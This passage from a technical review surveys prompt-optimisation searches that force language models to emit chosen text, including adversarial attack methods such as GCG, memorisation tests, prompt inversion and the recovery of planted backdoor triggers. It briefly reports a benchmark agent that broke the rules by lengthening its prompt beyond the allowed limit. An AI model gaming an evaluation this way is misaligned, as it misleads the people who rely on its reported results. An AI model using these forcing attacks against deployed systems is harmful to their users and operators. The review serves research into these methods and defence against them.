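The last row is a baseline, not a search method. It gives the loss per token of a model that assigns every token in its vocabulary the same probability. That loss is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 11.9 for Qwen's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

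This row supports reading the losses in *Claudini* as per-token averages. If they were sums over ten tokens, a uniform guess would score 119 on Qwen, while even the worst of the 33 methods averaged 17.77. A formula in the paper's appendix also divides by the number of target tokens.

On that reading, most methods are far from making a model produce random target text. GCG's average of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.2% for each target token, compared with about 0.08% for ARCA and about 0.01% for AutoPrompt. PEZ did no better than a uniform guess on four of the five models.

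A method can make progress and still score worse than a uniform guess. A trained model gives most of its probability to sensible text, so a random token usually gets much less than an equal share. The loss before any search is therefore probably well above 12.

The methods in the main comparison often seem to fail on targets that some prompt could produce. The prompt is longer than the target, so it has room for an instruction to repeat the target. An AI agent writing new search methods for the benchmark noticed this and put the target into the starting prompt. Its method reached an average loss of 0.04 on Qwen. For a ten-token target, any loss below 0.069 per token guarantees an exact match, so this method probably produced most of the targets exactly. *Claudini* leaves it out of the main comparison because it isn't a better way to search.

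### Differences between models

The results differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. ARCA has a better average than AutoPrompt only because it did far better on the two Gemma models, where it also beat GCG. AutoPrompt had a lower loss than ARCA on Qwen and both Llama models. PEZ had the worst average of the methods in the table, yet it beat AutoPrompt on Gemma-2-2B.

Gemma-2-2B was also the easiest model for most of the methods, perhaps partly because it is small. Each step takes fewer FLOPs on a smaller model, so the same budget allows more than three times as many steps on Gemma-2-2B as on a 7-billion-parameter model. An equal budget therefore makes comparisons between methods fairer, but not comparisons between models.

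### Searches without a gradient

Although the gradient ranks tokens poorly, using it evidently worked much better on this task than using no gradient at equal compute. Five of the benchmark's 33 methods use no gradients. The best of them averaged 10.51, and a version of random search averaged 12.33, compared with 4.43 for GCG.

The gap may exaggerate how much the gradient helps on other tasks. *Claudini* leaves out parts designed for safety-trained models, so it tests random search without its handwritten template and model-specific starting prompts, and PGD without the extra weight it normally gives to the first target token. The paper warns that a method that ranks poorly here isn't necessarily weak, since it may rely on features that don't help with random text.

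### Tuned methods and methods written by AI agents

All the figures so far for random targets use each method's default settings. *Claudini* also reports an automatic search that tried 100 combinations of settings for each of 25 methods, using Qwen. Tuning lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, with an improvement on all five models.

Tuning did not help every method. ADC's loss fell from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen, but it increased on each of the other four models, and its average rose from 4.47 to 6.03. Even on Qwen, the tuned settings partly overfitted to the targets used for tuning. Losses on those targets kept falling after losses on new targets had stopped improving.

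AI agents achieved lower losses by writing new methods. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 received the code and results of the existing methods and ran 100 experiments, first on Qwen, then on Llama-2, then on Gemma-7B. Its two best methods each averaged a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned existing method. A loss of 1.85 corresponds to a typical probability of about 16% per token.

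| Method | Qwen | Llama-2 | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| Best existing method, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Written by an agent | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The agent's gains carried over to Llama-3-8B, which it had never used. But on Llama-2, its method did worse than plain GCG with default settings, even though the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. ADC with default settings was still the best method on Gemma-2-2B, at 0.27.

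The comparison with automatic tuning is somewhat uneven because the tuning program could only adjust the settings of one method at a time and worked only on Qwen, while the agent could combine methods and worked on three models. Combining methods seems to have mattered a great deal. When the agent started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the targets it was working on was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. *Claudini* likewise attributes most of the progress to recombining and retuning earlier methods.

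Results also depended on which AI model the agent ran on. On new Qwen targets, the best method from an agent running on Kimi K2.6 reached 0.24, about the same as Claude's. An agent running on GLM-5.1 reached 3.64, worse than the best existing method after tuning.

### Why the rankings change between studies

GCG beat AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA on English sentences and, on average, on random tokens. Other parts of the ranking are less stable. Ben-Tov and Sharif observe that papers often report new variants as improvements on one another, although each paper uses different models and settings. Many papers also change both the objective and the search, so it is hard to tell which change caused an improvement.

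The kind of target makes the largest difference. AutoPrompt made GPT-2 produce 58% of senators' names and Vicuna produce 25% of English sentences, but it barely beat a uniform guess when the targets were random tokens on Qwen. These experiments also used different models and prompt lengths, so the targets can't account for the whole drop. Still, an auditor testing for a short, familiar phrase can reasonably expect a much higher success rate than the one for random tokens.

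Giving every method the same number of steps favours methods that use more compute per step. This doesn't explain the low rank of PEZ and GBDA, which also did badly with equal compute, but it might explain part of ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt in the senators experiment. With equal compute in *Claudini*, AutoPrompt was ahead of ARCA on three of the five models. The models and targets were also different, so this is only weak evidence that extra compute contributed to ARCA's lead.

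Tuning helped plain GCG about as much as switching to the best existing method did, so a paper that tunes its own method but runs GCG with default settings could report a large gain from an algorithm that is no better. *Claudini* urges researchers to give the methods they compare against the same tuning as their own. Implementation details also matter. In the 2023 trojan competition, the winning team's version of GCG scored far higher than the standard one.

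A method can have a lower average loss than another and also a lower match rate. Suppose method A produces the exact text for half of its targets, with a loss of 0.05, and gets stuck at a loss of 6 on the rest, while method B ends at a loss of 1.5 on every target and never produces the exact text. Method B's average loss is about half of method A's, even though its match rate is zero. *Claudini* gives no match rates for random targets, so its ranking shows which methods have the lowest average loss, but not which ones produce the exact target most often.

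A looser definition of success can also shrink the gap between methods. Zou and colleagues ran a second task on Vicuna in which they counted any response that attempted what the prompt asked for as a success. GCG succeeded in 99% of cases and AutoPrompt in 95%, although GCG had led by 63 percentage points on exact strings. Someone who needs only the right kind of output might therefore choose either method, but the choice matters a great deal when the text must be exact.

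## How prompt length and target length affect success

Longer targets should be harder to force because every target token has to rank first at its step. A longer prompt gives the search more ways to influence the output, but it also adds positions to search. The number of possible prompts limits how many different targets any search method can force.

### A limit from counting

Because greedy decoding gives each prompt only one completion, the $|V|^n$ prompts of $n$ tokens can produce at most $|V|^n$ of the $|V|^T$ possible targets of $T$ tokens. As a share of all targets, this is

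$$\frac{|V|^n}{|V|^T} = |V|^{\,n-T}.$$

With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, eight-token prompts can produce at most about 4 in 10 billion of all ten-token strings, and nine-token prompts at most 1 in 50,257. If a target consists of random tokens, there is almost certainly no prompt even one token shorter that produces it.

The limit hardly matters for ordinary text because such text makes up a tiny fraction of all strings. Suppose a model predicts ordinary text with an average loss of 3 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 5%. Then there are roughly $e^{3T}$ typical texts of $T$ tokens, or about 10^13 texts of ten tokens. GPT-2 has about 10^14 three-token prompts, so counting alone can't rule out a three-token prompt for every such text. At this loss, counting rules out only prompts shorter than about $3T/\ln|V|$ tokens, which is 28% of the target's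 length for GPT-2.

This doesn't show that such short prompts exist. Many prompts share a completion, and there may be no three-token prompt that makes a model write a particular sentence.

When the prompt is longer than the target, the limit exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. If the prompt also has room for an instruction to repeat the target, a prompt made of the instruction and the target usually works, though models don't always copy perfectly. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked the open model OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 50-token Wikipedia passages word for word, and it succeeded with about 70% of them.

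### Toxic comments of one to three tokens

Jones and colleagues measured how target length affects success for targets of one to three tokens. From 1.8 million comments on online articles, they kept those that at least half of the annotators considered toxic. This gave them 68 targets of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. They ran ARCA, AutoPrompt and GBDA five times on each target, at prompt lengths from two to eight tokens. As in their test with senators' names, the prompt could not share tokens with the target.

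On three-token targets, every method failed more often than it succeeded. ARCA did best in nearly every setting, and its relative lead was greatest on the longer targets. GBDA succeeded less than 1% of the time on three-token targets for GPT-2. Longer targets also took more time. When ARCA found a solution, it took 1.9 seconds on average for the shortest targets, 9.2 seconds for two tokens and 11.5 seconds for three. (The paper gives the first figure for two tokens as well, presumably a misprint for one.)

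There are 2.5 billion possible prompts of just two tokens, and there were only 592 three-token targets, so a shortage of prompts can't explain the failures. Some targets may still have had no prompt that produces them, so Jones and colleagues also calculated a normalised success rate, which excludes every target that no run of any method reached. On three-token targets for GPT-2, averaged over prompt lengths, the normalised rate was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA.

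This adjustment removes both impossible targets and possible ones that every search missed. If it raised GBDA's rate from below 1% to 4%, it probably removed at least about three quarters of the three-token targets, and ARCA's rate over all of those targets would be about 15% or less. This estimate is rough because the share removed may vary with prompt length.

The normalised rate also depends on luck. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of success in each run on every target. In five runs, it will succeed at least once on about 41% of the targets. If the calculation includes only those targets, the average success rate rises from 10% to 24%, even though none of the excluded targets was impossible.

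A method's normalised rate depends on the other methods in the comparison. If a stronger method reached twice as many targets, the normalised rates of all the others would halve without any change in their results. The rates are useful for comparing the three methods, but 58% doesn't measure the chance that ARCA will find a prompt when one exists.

### Forcing a single next token

*What's the Magic Word?* studies one-token targets, with a fixed passage of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia between the prompt and the target. The prompt has to change which token the model writes after the passage.

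Call the passage $x_0$ and the target token $y$, and let $R^k(x_0)$ be the reachable set, here the next tokens that prompts of at most $k$ tokens can force. The paper defines a model as $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a collection of passages and targets if

$$\Pr\big[\,y \notin R^k(x_0)\,\big] \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the share of targets that prompts of this length can't reach. A search gives only a cautious estimate of it, because it may miss prompts that exist. The experiments covered Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, with prompts of up to ten tokens:

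| Target token | Share reached |
|---|---|
| The token that came next in the original passage | over 97% on all three models |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | at least 85% on all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the most to the least likely | 46% on Falcon-7B |

The first row rests on 5,000 passages, but the second on only 25, each with 75 targets.

Unlikely tokens were harder to reach overall. But among the evenly drawn targets that the search reached, the prompt length needed had almost no relation to how likely the token was without the prompt. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. A token's low probability without a prompt is therefore weak evidence that a short prompt can't produce it.

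The search tried short prompts first. For one, two and three tokens it used the backwards method described earlier, which tries the whole vocabulary at each new position. If this failed, it ran GCG at four, six, eight and ten tokens, stopping at the first success. Failure at one token proves that no one-token prompt works, because the search tested them all, but at longer lengths it tested only some of the combinations.

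This procedure also makes it hard to isolate the effect of length. The success rate for ten tokens includes all successes at shorter lengths, and the program had made up to seven attempts by that point, so some of the improvement could come from the repeated attempts.

GCG did better than the backwards search only on prompts of four or more tokens. The backwards search may have done better on shorter prompts partly because it runs more tests. On Falcon, which has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, it runs about 197,000 tests to build a three-token prompt, while each GCG search runs about 26,000. The backwards search never revises a token it has chosen, which probably matters more as the prompt gets longer.

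The paper also proves a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. The layer's output for the fixed passage alone has one part in the direction of the desired output and another at right angles to it. The prompt has to cancel the second part, but no prompt of $k$ tokens can do so if that part is longer than $k\gamma$ at any position. Here $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the passage and the maximum length of the prompt's vectors.

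The limit rises in proportion to the prompt length $k$, so a longer prompt can outweigh more of the fixed text. But the theorem covers only one layer with continuous vectors, so it can't be used to identify the tokens that a complete model will never produce.

### Whole sentences

*Talking Nonsense* measures the effect of target length using longer texts. It uses GCG with 20-token prompts on 800 sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and the collection of harmful strings that Zou and colleagues used. A search counted as successful if the model's greedy output contained the target text, even if more text followed.

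| Target length | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 tokens | 91% | 71% |
| More than 22 tokens | below 20% | below 10% |

These rates fall faster than they would if every target token had the same independent chance of failing. If 91% of ten-token targets succeed, a constant chance per token would give 75% at 30 tokens. For Llama, the same calculation gives 36%. So it seems that either the later tokens of a long target are harder to force or the search has more trouble satisfying many conditions at once.

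The study suggests that a gibberish prompt mainly influences the first few tokens, because each later token also depends on the target text before it. This is plausible for a sentence with a surprising name or number near the end. But the preceding words can also make later ones easier to predict, so a long target isn't necessarily harder for this reason. The search ran for 1,000 steps regardless of target length, and the longest targets may have needed more.

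The kind of text may also explain some of the difference. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the match rate was 40% for Wikipedia sentences, 29% for headlines and 20% for emails. If these sources differ in typical length, the comparison by length partly reflects the kind of text. For random strings of various lengths, the success rate was below 3%.

Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens on Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the match rate from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines. Each rate comes from 200 targets, so gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

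More recent experiments give less information about length. *Claudini* keeps prompt and target length fixed in its test with random tokens. In a separate run with another objective, one of its AI agents ran out of legitimate improvements and turned to several tricks, including making the prompt longer than the rules allowed. These lowered the loss on the example it was working on but didn't help on new ones.

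*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* searches for prompts that make Gemma 2 2B answer in German, varying the prompt length from 5 to 50 tokens with five runs at each length. Longer prompts could make the model answer in German more often, but going beyond 20 tokens brought minimal gain and took more time. Answering in German is a much looser goal than producing one exact text, so exact targets may still benefit from prompts longer than 20 tokens.

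### More solutions and more positions

Adding a token to the prompt multiplies the number of possible prompts by $|V|$. If the same proportion of them produce the target, the number of solutions also grows by a factor of $|V|$. This wouldn't help someone who guesses prompts at random, because the chance that any one guess works stays the same.

A coordinate search can benefit because it moves from prompt to prompt by single swaps. With more positions, it has more swaps to choose from, and a prompt is less likely to be one that no swap improves. The extra positions also make each step less thorough. The table shows what happens with GCG's usual settings on Llama-2, which has about 32,000 tokens, for a 16-token target:

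| | 20-token prompt | 30-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Possible single-token swaps | 640,000 | 960,000 |
| Swaps on the shortlists | 5,120 | 7,680 |
| Tests per step, as a share of the shortlists | 10% | 7% |
| Average changes per position in 500 steps | 25 | 17 |
| Tokens processed in each test | 36 | 46 |

The longer prompt takes about 28% more compute for the same number of steps, even without chat formatting. If compute were fixed instead, each position would get even fewer changes. Extra tokens should therefore help most when the prompt is short, and the benefit should shrink once the search can no longer explore all the positions properly.

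Letting the search choose the length doesn't seem to help much, judging by the results for PGD with variable length.

Recovery is different, because only the original prompt counts. A longer hidden prompt adds positions to search without adding correct answers.

### Searching for the shortest prompt

To measure memorisation, an auditor needs the shortest prompt that makes the model produce the target. Schwarzschild and colleagues propose a test called the adversarial compression ratio, which divides the target's length by the length of this prompt. They count a target as memorised if the ratio is above 1.

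Schwarzschild and colleagues' program, MiniPrompt, looks for the shortest prompt that produces a given text by running GCG at different prompt lengths. It starts with five random tokens and up to 200 steps. After a success it tries one token fewer, and after a failure it tries five more. Whenever the prompt gets longer, the program allows 20% more steps, because they found that longer prompts usually need more. Each GCG run stops as soon as it finds an exact match.

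Suppose GCG can find prompts for some target only at lengths of eight tokens or more. MiniPrompt fails at five, succeeds at ten, nine and eight, and fails at seven. It would try twelve next, but it already has a shorter solution, so it stops and returns the eight-token prompt.

The result is an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt, so the reported ratio may be too low. The process ends after a single failed search at seven tokens, although another random start might have succeeded. Even if no seven-token prompt works, a prompt of fewer than seven tokens could, because adding a token to a working prompt can change its completion. With models below 7 billion parameters on one RTX A4000 GPU, the process took a few minutes for easily compressed texts and up to about ten hours for the hardest.

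### What the compression ratio shows about memorisation

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the ratio on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with public training data. Of 100 famous quotations, 47% had a ratio above 1, and the average was 1.17. Random Wikipedia sentences from the training data had a lower average ratio, but some, mostly ones that appear many times online, also counted as memorised. News sentences published after the model's training never had a ratio above 1. Replacing GCG with random search gave the same pattern with slightly longer prompts, so the result doesn't depend on the gradient.

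They also tested 100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens and never found a prompt shorter than the string. They offer this as evidence that the method doesn't produce false positives, but the counting limit already makes this result almost certain. At most about 1 in 50,000 random strings has a shorter prompt, so the chance that any of the 100 had one was at most about 0.2%. The news sentences are a much better check, because counting doesn't rule out short prompts for ordinary text.

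When ChatGPT paraphrased the 100 famous quotations, 11% of the paraphrases still had a ratio above 1. Some may have stayed very close to the originals, but it seems unlikely that many of these exact sentences were in the training data. A high ratio may therefore sometimes result from training on a similar text rather than on the text itself.

Cooper and colleagues tested the method on a sentence that Llama 2 13B can't have seen, a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. A 22-token prompt elicited the 23-token remark, a ratio of target length to prompt length of 1.05. For a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, they found a 14-token prompt, a ratio of 1.21. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but a ratio above 1 doesn't prove it, because Brunson's remark also had a ratio above 1.

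The Brunson result has two weaknesses as a counterexample. Cooper and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if the target's tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9, rather than requiring an exact match under greedy decoding. For 23 tokens, this threshold allows a joint probability as low as 9%, which is too low to guarantee a match. The prompt also contains many of the remark's own words, including "worst", "possible" and "scenario", so part of the information came from the prompt.

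Shared words are also a problem for the original method. In an example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, a four-token prompt for "To be or not to be, that is the question" contains the letters "TOBE". Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for each target token it reuses. The Brunson prompt is one token shorter than its target, so a total penalty above one token would bring its ratio below 1. The Gretzky prompt shares no words with its target, so its ratio would stay the same.

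They relaxed the success criterion because of a fault in the published code. The code checks a prompt by running the model once over the prompt and target together, and doesn't use the text the model generates from the prompt. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic, but generation with stored internal vectors rounds slightly differently. In 11 of 16 runs, the code accepted a prompt that failed to produce the target when the model generated text. GCG stops at the first match, when a target token may be only slightly more probable than the next candidate, so a small rounding difference can change the output. An auditor should therefore confirm every success by generating the text.

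Cooper and colleagues recommend running the same search on comparable texts that were certainly not in the training data. If $N$ such texts serve as controls, and $m$ of them score at least as high as the text under test, they calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + m}{N + 1}.$$

The compression ratio could serve as the score, and a small p-value would mean that almost no unseen text scores as high as the quotation. With 99 unseen texts as controls, a quotation whose ratio exceeded all of theirs would have a p-value of 0.01. The test's reliability depends on how closely the controls match the quotation. It would require 99 extra shortest-prompt searches, though later tests on similar texts could reuse the controls.

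Target length also affects how strong this evidence is, because a model can often guess a short text without having seen it. When Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the beginning of a Wikipedia article, its greedy output matched the next ten tokens for 7.5% of articles from its training data and 1.8% of articles written later. Memorisation therefore can't account for about a quarter of the matches for training articles at this length.

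## Whether the search recovers the original prompt

Finding a prompt that makes a model produce a text does not show that anyone used that prompt to produce it. Researchers can measure recovery only when they already know the original prompt, so they have used triggers planted in a model during training and prompts they ran through a model themselves.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The organisers of a 2023 competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, trained a Pythia language model to write each of 100 target strings in response to ten different prompts, called triggers. The targets included insults and destructive computer commands. Some triggers were ordinary sentences, and others were strings of random characters. Entrants received all 100 targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after this training. They had to find the triggers for the other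 80 targets.

The organisers scored entries in two ways, both based on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many short word sequences two texts share. The forcing score compares the model's greedy output with the target. The other score, called recall, compares the submitted prompts with the real triggers. For a target with real triggers $Y$ and submitted prompts $X$, it is

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} \text{BLEU}(x, y).$$

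Recall is the average similarity between each real trigger and the submitted prompt that most resembles it. An entrant can therefore get a recall of 0.16 without finding any complete trigger, if the submitted prompts share fragments with the real ones.

Maloyan and colleagues give both scores for the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Recall | Forcing score |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
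| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Universal triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, published code | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Random sentences in the style of the known triggers, written without using the model, would score between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall because some words would match by accident. The winning entry did no better, and the other methods did worse. ARCA had the second-highest forcing score and the lowest recall.

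*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), written by the winning team, describes the same outcome. On the team's own computers, their searches found prompts that made the model produce every target text, and other leading teams came close. No entrant identified the planted triggers.

### Why better optimisation did not find the triggers

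The winners improved GCG partly by changing its objective. To make the search concentrate on the least probable target token, they replaced the summed target loss with a soft version of the maximum. If $\ell_i$ is the negative log probability of target token $i$, this is

$$\frac{1}{\omega} \log\left(\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} e^{\omega \ell_i}\right),$$

which approaches the largest $\ell_i$ as $\omega$ grows. Tuning GCG's settings also cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17.

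These changes made forcing easier but could not help with recovery, because most planted triggers were not the best prompts for their targets, even among similar prompts. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the planted triggers, it stayed at about 33% of them in the model used for the final test, and at only 5.5% in an earlier model that the organisers had released for practice. Fifty steps of GCG from the planted triggers lowered the loss by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the practice model. A search that minimises the target loss would therefore move away from most of the real triggers even if it reached them.

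The organisers had tried to prevent this with extra training that made unplanned triggers harder to find. That training is probably why the final model did better on this test. Entrants also tried other objectives, but none singled out the planted triggers.

Unexpectedly, a known trigger for one target was a good starting point when searching for a prompt that makes the model produce an unrelated target. The search sometimes succeeded within one to three steps. The planted triggers seem to share some internal structure, but nobody in the competition used this to identify them.

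An auditor of a real model would usually have less information than the entrants, who knew the exact targets, some of the triggers and the original weights. But the entrants had to find the triggers, and Straznickas and colleagues expect it to be much easier to detect only that someone has tampered with a model.

### Recovering random prompts

Skapars and colleagues tested recovery without planted triggers. They ran 10,000 random-token prompts, 1,000 of each length from one to ten tokens, through TinyStories-33M. Each method then had to find the prompt from its length and the model's output, which was given either as the probability of every vocabulary entry for the first output token or as 25 tokens of text.

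| Method | Whole prompt right, full scores | Tokens right, full scores | Whole prompt right, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 83.8% | 3.6% |
| PIA | 19.7% | 30.6% | 0.0% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 17.7% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 29.1% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 15.9% | 1.6% |
| Trained inversion model | 3.9% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

SODA is the mixture search described earlier. PIA optimises free vectors and then tests nearby real tokens at each position. The inversion model is a small network trained to predict prompts from outputs.

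A tenth of the prompts had only one token. With full scores, trying all 50,257 tokens would recover those prompts, so GCG and ARCA recovered barely more than this simple method would. But GCG got 29.1% of individual tokens right, far more than PEZ, which suggests that GCG often got stuck with a partly correct prompt.

Skapars and colleagues tuned every method and gave GCG and ARCA enough steps that their longest searches took about as long as SODA's. But they left out GCG's variants, which they considered specific to attacks on safety-trained models. *Claudini* later found that several variants beat plain GCG on random targets too, so SODA's lead over the best form of coordinate search may be smaller.

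### How much text identifies a prompt

Recovery from text can fail because the search finds a different prompt that works, or because it finds none. Skapars and colleagues provide the figures to separate these cases for prompts of one to three tokens, after 1,000 steps of SODA. They report how often it found the original, and what share of the prompts it accepted as solutions were wrong. Dividing the first figure by the share that were right gives the rate at which it found any solution:

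| Output text known | Found any solution (calculated) | Found the original | Share of solutions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | about 39% | 0.7% | 98.2% |
| 5 tokens | about 27% | 5.7% | 78.6% |
| 10 tokens | about 18% | 9.1% | 48.8% |
| 25 tokens | about 17% | 14.8% | 15.0% |
| 50 tokens | 16.5% | 16.5% | 0% |
| 100 tokens | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |

When the output was one token long, nearly every solution the search found differed from the original prompt. Every solution for 50-token outputs was the original, but the search failed to find a solution in more than 80% of cases. Finding a prompt that produces a given text can therefore mean recovering the original when the text is much longer than the prompt and the prompt's length is known.

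Recovering a longer prompt requires more text. If ordinary text has an average loss of 3 nats per token, as in the earlier estimate, there are about 10^32 typical texts of 25 tokens, far more than the 10^14 possible three-token prompts but far fewer than the 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. On average, around 10^14 ten-token prompts would share each text, and no search method could identify the original. On these assumptions, 25 tokens of text are enough only for prompts of up to about seven tokens.

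Knowing what people are likely to write can help in choosing between prompts that fit the output equally well. Skapars and colleagues trained an inversion model on sentences from children's stories, and it recovered 29.4% of similar sentences from 25 tokens of output. A version trained on random tokens recovered 0.5% of random prompts.

### Why full scores nearly fix the prompt

Text generated by greedy decoding shows only which token had the highest probability at each step. The probabilities contain much more information, because a small change in the prompt usually alters them slightly even when the most likely token stays the same.

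*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same internal vector at their last token, so this vector should identify the prompt. The model computes its next-token scores from this vector. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of being in it. Some weights give the two prompts different vectors, so the function isn't zero everywhere. The paper also proves that training by gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the thin set.

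Someone could still deliberately build an exception, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. To check real models, the paper compared 100,000 prompts in pairs, about 5 billion comparisons, and found no two with the same vector. It also found none in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits.

The theorem concerns internal vectors, but the scores should normally be just as informative. The model computes them by multiplying the vector by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives far more scores than the vector has coordinates, so the vector can normally be recovered from them. The argument depends on the prompt consisting of real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that when arbitrary inputs are allowed, an input that approximately reproduces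 a model's output need not resemble the original at all.

In practice, even a few of the model's scores help a lot in recovering the prompt. On prompts of one to three tokens, SODA recovered 99.9% from the full scores of one output token and 91.8% from only the 100 highest. Given only the top token's probability at each step, it recovered 43.8% from 25 output tokens, compared with 14.8% from the text alone. When it had that probability for at least two output tokens, none of the solutions it found was wrong.

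A unique answer can still be very hard to find. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* gave PEZ the internal vectors for every position of 20-token GPT-2 prompts, which is far more information than the scores for one output token. PEZ ran for an average of 102 minutes per prompt and recovered none of them. Trying tokens in random order, one position at a time, recovered all of them in 65 minutes each.

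### Prompt length and model

With full scores, SODA's success depended heavily on the length of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of random prompts that it recovered within 100,000 steps:

| Model | Vocabulary | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 95.9 | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 76.2 | 12.9 | 0.2 |
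| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 50,257 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 71.4 | 10.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 151,936 | 96.2 | 87.2 | 35.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 151,936 | 99.6 | 74.1 | 14.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Skapars and colleagues conclude that prompt length and vocabulary size affect recovery more than the number of parameters does. The two GPT-2 models support this, since the larger one was about as easy to invert as the smaller. The evidence on vocabulary size is weaker, because only the Qwen models had a larger vocabulary and they differ from the others in many other ways. The Qwen models also fit the conclusion about parameters less well, since the larger one was clearly harder to invert than the smaller for prompts of four to eight tokens.

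Natural text was easier to recover than random tokens. On TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered 87.6% of prompts taken from Reddit comments and 95.7% of prompts from children's stories like those in the model's training data. When Skapars and colleagues ran it from 100 different starting points, it recovered some sentences of up to 17 tokens.

Another test used 5,000 synthetic messages of 15 to 24 tokens that contained invented personal details. SODA recovered none of the messages completely. It got 139 of the roughly 20,000 private tokens right, including nine from passwords, while PEZ got 54 and GCG 29.

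### What a failed search proves

A failed search can't by itself rule out that a prompt exists, but Skapars and colleagues argue that success rates can make it informative in disputes over whether a company's model wrote a harmful text. SODA finds 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps. If it runs for 1,000 steps without success, they say, one can conclude with 90% confidence that any prompt behind the text is not four tokens long.

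The 90% is the chance of finding a four-token prompt if there is one. The chance that there is one, given that the search failed, also depends on how likely it was beforehand. If that prior probability is $q$ and the search succeeds at rate $s$, the probability after a failure is

$$\frac{q(1-s)}{1-qs}.$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, this is 9%, close to the figure Skapars and colleagues imply. But if other evidence had already made a four-token prompt 90% likely, it would still be 47% likely after the failed search. If the search had instead failed after 100,000 steps, where SODA's success rate on four-token prompts is 99.4%, the 47% would be 5%. Repeating the 1,000-step search would only produce the same result, because SODA uses no random numbers until its first restart at step 1,500.

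The success rate must also come from similar cases. The 90% applies to random prompts on a very small model, with the full scores available, but someone accusing a company would probably have only the text. With 50 tokens of text, SODA found 16.5% of prompts of up to three tokens, so a failed search would lower a 50% chance only to about 45%. Ordinary prompts are also much longer than four tokens, and an auditor who doesn't know the length has to try every plausible length. Even with full scores, a failed search for a ten-token prompt on TinyStories-33M would lower a 50% chance only to 46%.

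A success with full scores is much stronger evidence. When Skapars and colleagues ran SODA with the wrong prompt length, for lengths of one to five tokens, it never found a solution, so a prompt it does find is very probably the original.

An auditor who has the model's internal vectors can also tell when a recovered prompt is wrong. Słowikowski and Majewski ran the recovered tokens through GPT-2 and added up the mismatch with the original vectors. By the end of the prompt, the totals for correct and incorrect recoveries differed by a factor of about ten billion. The mismatch also jumped at the first wrong token, which showed where the error began.

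### Recovering planted triggers since the competition

Skapars and colleagues also applied SODA to the practice model from the Trojan Detection Challenge. SODA recovered six planted triggers exactly, each in under 1,000 steps. Four were lists of five unrelated words, and two were strings of letters and digits. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary and don't say how many triggers they tried, so the success rate is unknown.

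SODA solved a different problem from the one that had defeated the entrants, because it received the scores the model produced from the real trigger, while the entrants had only the target text. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger would have those scores only if someone had recorded them when the trigger was used.

Later methods have recovered short triggers without such records. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, start from a list of promising single tokens and extend them one token at a time, looking for triggers that make a classifier confidently choose the wrong class. A word can also do this because it belongs with that class, as "wonderful" does with positive reviews. They therefore favour candidates whose internal vectors don't resemble those of genuine examples of that class, and they report recovering the planted phrases.

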